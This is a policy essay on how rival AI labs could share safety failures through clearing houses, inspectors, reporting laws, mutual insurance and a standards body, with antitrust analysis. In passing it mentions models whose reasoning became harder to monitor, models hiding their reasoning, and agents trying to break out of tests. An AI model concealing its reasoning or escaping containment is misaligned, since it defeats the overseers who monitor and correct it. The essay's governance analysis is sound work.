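Rival AI labs exchange attack methods, which have little competitive value. Nuclear plants open their operations to inspectors from other utilities, but there is no public example of a frontier lab doing the same with its training methods, which are much more valuable competitively. Both cases fit the objection that competition would limit sharing in an AI version of INPO.

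Progress figures are an exception, because OpenAI shared them even though they revealed more to rivals about its position than any incident report has. Sharing them is consistent with the inequality when the danger is large enough, and Pachocki gave almost exactly that reason. The decision was also easier because a loss curve shows how much a model has improved but not what was done to improve it.

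Hardly any near misses at AI labs have become public, although competition gives labs only a weak reason to hide them, since most would be of little commercial use to a rival. Labs may be sharing some privately through the Forum. If they aren't, fear of regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity is a more likely explanation than fear of rivals, as it was for the oil companies that stayed out of SafeOCS.

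The hardest information to share is the cause of a fault that arose in training. Before his dismissal, Korbak was helping to find out why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. Every other lab would benefit from the answer, since any of them could make the same mistake. But if the cause was a technique that also made Astra more capable, OpenAI could not explain the fault without revealing the technique to its rivals.

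## What could let rival AI labs share without giving up their secrets?

Rival AI labs could copy most of INPO's work if an independent body collected their reports and circulated warnings that left out the labs' methods. The hardest part to copy is inspection by engineers on loan from competitors, because those engineers would return to their own labs knowing how a rival trains its models. Permanent inspectors could do that job instead, but the labs would then learn less from one another.

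### INPO's methods, one by one

The middle column below is a judgement based on what each method would reveal.

| What INPO does | What a rival lab could gain | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Circulates reports of failures without the plant's name | Little from most incidents, but a lot if the cause lies in how the lab trains its models | A clearing house that passes on the symptoms and leaves out the cause |
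| Sends inspectors lent by other members | Training methods, failed experiments and release plans | Permanent inspectors who can't go on to work for a rival |
| Reads out grades to all the chief executives | A sales argument against a lab with a bad grade | Grades that go to the lab's board, its insurer and a regulator |
| Sets standards for training staff | Almost nothing | Nothing needs replacing |
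| Gives the insurer a way to judge each plant | Nothing, if the insurer keeps quiet | A mutual insurer that the labs own together |

Staff training would be the easiest to copy. INPO accredits the courses that utilities use to train their operators, maintenance workers and engineers. AI labs could accredit courses for the people who test dangerous models. The three break-ins that Anthropic announced in July 2026 involved a badly configured test environment. Labs could share a course on cutting such environments off from the internet without revealing anything about how they build their models.

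A grade from 1 to 5 doesn't reveal a lab's methods either, but a competitor's sales staff could use a bad one to win customers. Utility executives had no use for another plant's bad grade, because they couldn't take its customers. Labs could hear their own grades in private, but then a chief executive whose lab got a 4 wouldn't have to explain it to the others, and having to explain is much of what makes INPO's meetings effective. Rivalry might also make sharing grades with the whole group work better, since few executives would want to look careless in front of a direct competitor.

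Inspectors lent by other labs are the biggest problem because a lab, like an oil company, has little control over what a visitor sees. An engineer who spends two weeks among a lab's staff might notice that it has abandoned an approach on which the engineer's own employer is about to spend $500 million. The engineer could help the employer by arguing against the project, without copying a document or breaking a promise, and might not even remember where the doubts came from.

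OpenAI's engineers are probably better placed than almost anyone to inspect Anthropic's training for faults, but they could also profit most from seeing it. They might also have a reason to exaggerate a fault if a bad report could delay Anthropic's next release.

### Why removing names protects so little

A clearing house is a trusted third party that collects reports from rivals, removes identifying details and shares the lessons, as NASA and MITRE do in aviation. Removing a lab's name can protect it from lawsuits and bad publicity but doesn't protect its secrets, because a rival can use an explanation of a training technique just as well without knowing which lab it came from.

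Anonymity also wouldn't hide the lab very well. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so a member reading another's anonymous report can already narrow the source to five labs. If the report describes an unusual kind of model, only one or two labs may fit.

Averages have the same weakness. Suppose a lab had 2 serious incidents per million test runs, and the clearing house publishes an average of 3, counting every lab equally. The lab can work out the average of all the others:

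average of the others = (number of members × published average − own figure) ÷ (number of members − 1)

| Members | Average of the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.50 |
| 6 | 3.20 |
| 47 | 3.02 |

When a group publishes the average of its members' figures, each member of a group of two can work out the other's exact figure. A member learns almost nothing beyond the average if the group has 47 members, as ASIAS did in 2019, counting airlines. But only seven airlines joined ASIAS at the start, when anonymity was nearly as weak as it would be for AI labs. They could accept weak anonymity because their rivals had little commercial use for the data.

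An AI clearing house would therefore have to remove some of the content as well as the names. Suppose a lab discovers that a new training technique makes its model hide its reasoning. The lab could tell the clearing house everything, and the clearing house could pass on only a description of the behaviour and a set of questions that triggers it. Other labs would try the questions on their own models, and any lab that found the problem could look for the cause itself.

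This would take longer than learning the cause directly, and a lab that had not yet tried the technique would get no warning. The clearing house could reduce these problems by releasing the full explanation a year or so later. By then, rivals would often have learned the technique anyway as staff moved between companies. If the danger was severe, a year would be too long, and the lab would have to choose between keeping its secret and protecting everyone.

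### Inspectors who can't go to a rival

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear site and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. Similar inspectors at an AI lab could see as much of the lab as INPO's teams see of a plant, without reporting to a competitor.

Inspectors would still be very attractive recruits, so they would need to stay away from rival labs for a while after leaving. Federal law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they recently examined for one year after they leave their agency. That rule is meant to prevent favouritism, and it lets the examiner join a different bank. A rule for AI inspectors would have to cover, above all, rivals of the labs they inspected, because those rivals would profit from what the inspectors know.

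Such a rule would be hard to write into a contract in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because state law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. The legislature could create an exception, or the inspection body could pay departing inspectors to wait until their knowledge was out of date. If ten inspectors left each year and each received $1 million, the annual cost would be $10 million, about a tenth of INPO's 2010 budget.

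Inspectors who visit several labs also carry lessons from one to another, whether they mean to or not. Someone who has watched a technique go wrong at one lab will recognise the problem at the next. The inspector could ask the second lab to run a specific test without explaining why, but even that request gives a hint, and the lab's engineers might work out what happened at the first lab.

The nearest existing arrangement is much weaker. In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to have an independent external auditor check their internal controls, and to set up board committees to read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). They later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but the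 auditors have no deadline for finishing (The Next Web, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, 2026). Each auditor's findings go to the board of the company it audits, so the accord protects secrets well but doesn't give any lab a way to learn from another's failures.

California may go further. In November it unveiled proposals that include independent monitors for AI labs (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The proposals are not yet law.

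### Reports to government

Governments already require labs to report some incidents. A legal duty removes much of the incentive problem, because a lab that stays silent to protect its competitive position risks a fine. The three main laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027), and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

| | Who receives the report | Deadline | What other labs see |
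|---|---|---|---|
| California | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | At most, what the office puts in its yearly report |
| EU | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing automatically |

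None of these laws gives a lab access to its rivals' reports. This protects secrets but repeats a weakness of the system before Three Mile Island, when an engineer's warning could reach the regulator and go no further. An official who understood the danger could alert the other labs, but the laws don't make that anyone's main job.

They also leave out most near misses. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes. It includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It would usually not cover an agent's failed attempt to break out of a test.

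*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the EU's rules as a coordinated way to improve safety practices at every lab. The rules require each company to evaluate its models, reduce the risks and report on them. Labs don't need to exchange anything to do this, so rivalry is no obstacle.

A lab will also be more frank with a government that it trusts to keep a report within the agency that receives it. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, an independent division, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company that expects its report of an embarrassing failure to reach political staff will probably disclose little more than the law requires.

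### Insuring one another

Trout's proposal for compulsory insurance could give labs a financial reason to warn one another. Insurance normally makes firms less careful, because someone else will pay for part of the damage. But an insurer can also make firms more careful by inspecting them, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the second effect is larger, and that this is most likely for catastrophes that hurt people other than the firm's own customers. Customers already punish firms for faulty products, so an insurer has less to add when they are the ones harmed.

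Trout therefore wants a narrow requirement that covers only the catastrophic risks ordinary policies exclude. It would encourage a few major developers to set up one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. A lab could not satisfy it with a "pure captive", an insurer that a company owns to insure itself. Trout doesn't expect labs to create such a mutual unless the law makes them.

Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so each gains when another avoids one. The figures from the disclosure inequality example show how much this could matter. With those figures and full rivalry, a lab loses $15 million by reporting a failure. Suppose six labs share the cost of an accident equally through a mutual, and the report still makes the accident 1 percentage point less likely.

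| Damage the mutual covers | Each lab's share | Amount added to g | Net gain from reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | −$15 million |
| $500 million | $83 million | $0.8 million | −$14.2 million |
| $9 billion | $1.5 billion | $15 million | $0 |
| $12 billion | $2 billion | $20 million | $5 million |

A very large mutual insurer could lead even complete rivals to share safety information, but a small one would have little effect. Insurers have not reached that size for nuclear power. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner.

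The mutual could also act as the clearing house. Its inspectors would see every member's failures, and it could require all of them to take a precaution without revealing whose accident had prompted it. Members that refused would lose insurance that the law required them to have.

Thomas doubts that insurers could judge the risk well enough. For decades, insurers failed to make companies' computers more secure, because the relevant data was secret and soon out of date. They have had more success recently, mostly by insisting on basic precautions such as installing software updates promptly. This suggests that an AI insurer might get rid of labs' worst habits but struggle to identify the best ones.

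Nuclear history is another reason for caution. Complacent utilities stood to share the losses from a large accident, but that didn't lead them to warn one another before Three Mile Island. AI labs are less complacent about catastrophe than the utilities were, at least in public.

### What rivals may lawfully tell each other

American antitrust law allows competitors to share some information. Courts almost automatically treat agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers as illegal, but they judge most exchanges of information by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court recognised that such exchanges don't always harm competition.

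An account of how an agent escaped from a test last spring is therefore fairly safe to share, since rivals can't use it to raise prices or coordinate their products. A list of planned release dates is riskier, because labs could use it to avoid launching at the same time. An agreement not to train models above a certain size directly limits output. Felstead's list of useful forms of cooperation covers this range, from reporting near misses to a joint pause when a model crosses a danger threshold.

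For thirty years, antitrust officials also offered a rule of thumb for surveys of prices and wages in health care, and other industries relied on it too. Officials would not normally object to a survey if an independent body ran it, the data was more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each figure, and no company accounted for more than a quarter of a figure's weight. They withdrew the rule in 2023. AI labs would have had trouble meeting it anyway, because Anthropic and OpenAI would each probably exceed a quarter of any figure weighted by revenue. With so few labs, it is also hard to keep each one's data anonymous, and easier for them to coordinate.

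There is now little official advice on cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines in 2024. They were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Felstead argues that this uncertainty can prevent useful cooperation even when it is lawful. A company has to pay to fight an antitrust case even if it wins, and if it loses to private plaintiffs, it owes three times the damage. Felstead proposes official guidance and a safe harbour, a rule that labs can't be punished for sharing within set limits. Congress has created similar protections before. A 2015 law allowed companies to exchange warnings about computer attacks without breaking antitrust law, and an older one limits the damages that registered joint research ventures can face. In *Antitrust Uncertainty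 and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

In September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They sued six days after the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

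Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote that the government should mediate between labs, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption.

Washington was mostly hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Some senators tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to jointly limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

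In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat labs that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities. Most opposed a formal exemption as unnecessary but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. For example, a company can ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

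The subscribers' suit is mainly about the slowdown, although the Forum's members had been exchanging reports of attacks and flaws for more than a year before it was filed. Slowing down is legally much riskier than sharing failures, so antitrust law is a weak excuse for keeping quiet about an accident. It is a better reason for caution about unreleased models, because talk about their dangers can easily turn into talk about when to release them.

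### A standards body modelled on finance

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, labs would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States.

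FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, which compete fiercely. Thomas explains that they accept its authority because a brokerage firm must join to trade securities for customers. FINRA writes rules for the industry, examines its members and can fine them or bar them from it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals. This legal arrangement also lets rival firms agree on standards of conduct without breaking antitrust law. Because all members must follow the same rules, being careful doesn't put a firm at a disadvantage.

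Brokers' secrets are also fairly safe with FINRA, because its examiners are its own employees and don't show one firm's records to another. FINRA publishes a yearly report of common failings and good practices without naming the firms involved. Leaving out names hides a firm's identity much better among FINRA's thousands of members than it would among a handful of AI labs.

The planned AI authority resembles FINRA in form but so far lacks its power. The labs wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The labs then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by early 2027. By early December, they had not announced a launch or explained how the authority would enforce anything.

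A Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, by 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives four planned tasks:

- supporting tests of models by outsiders before release
- writing rules for how labs report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how labs should carry out promises they have already made
- deciding who is qualified to audit a lab.

The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself. The plan is mostly about standards, and only its incident rules come close to information sharing. Those rules could require labs to warn one another, or only to file a form with the government. No public description of the plan makes clear who would read the reports.

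Standards suit rivals well because a lab can follow one without revealing anything. A rule that every lab must test its models for dangerous biological knowledge also removes the advantage of skipping the test. But people can only write a standard if they already know what to test for, and much of what INPO teaches its members comes from failures that nobody expected.

Thomas would have Congress add the missing power. The law would turn the Frontier Model Forum into a self-regulatory body, require every company above a certain size to join, and create a new agency to supervise it. The body could suspend a model released without the required tests. Staff on loan from the labs would help write the rules for audits, which is a safer use of their expertise than having them inspect rival labs.

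### Cartels, outsiders and leaks

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Finance shows that the danger is real. In 1994 economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices, from which the dealers profited, at 25 cents or more. The dealers' self-regulatory body, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to stop the practice, and the SEC later made the body give more board seats to outsiders.

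An AI body could have independent directors from the start, keep sales and product staff out of its meetings and publish its rules. Even some opponents of an exemption accept that labs should talk. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they also propose a way to structure safety talks. Sharing failures requires much less public trust than agreeing to slow down, because nobody has to discuss prices, output or release dates.

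Smaller companies worry instead that the leaders will write rules only the leaders can afford. Thomas replies that the most capable models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of following the rules would keep few competitors out. This is a good answer for a company trying to match Anthropic, but a weaker one for a company that makes cheaper models, particularly if someone finds a way to reach dangerous abilities at a much lower cost.

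Leaving such companies out causes problems too. The planned authority doesn't expect to evaluate Meta or most developers of open models in its first round, although it could include them once their models are capable enough. The offshore oil industry's figures missed most deaths partly because many contractors never joined its safety centre. An AI body could lower that risk by charging small companies low fees and sending them warnings before they are large enough to be inspected.

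Leaks may be the hardest problem. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every leading lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A single break-in could then expose all the labs, a risk they don't face while each keeps its own secrets.

The body can limit the damage by holding as little information as possible. Inspectors could work on a lab's own computers and take away only their conclusions, and the clearing house could destroy each original report after writing a warning, as NASA does with pilots' reports.
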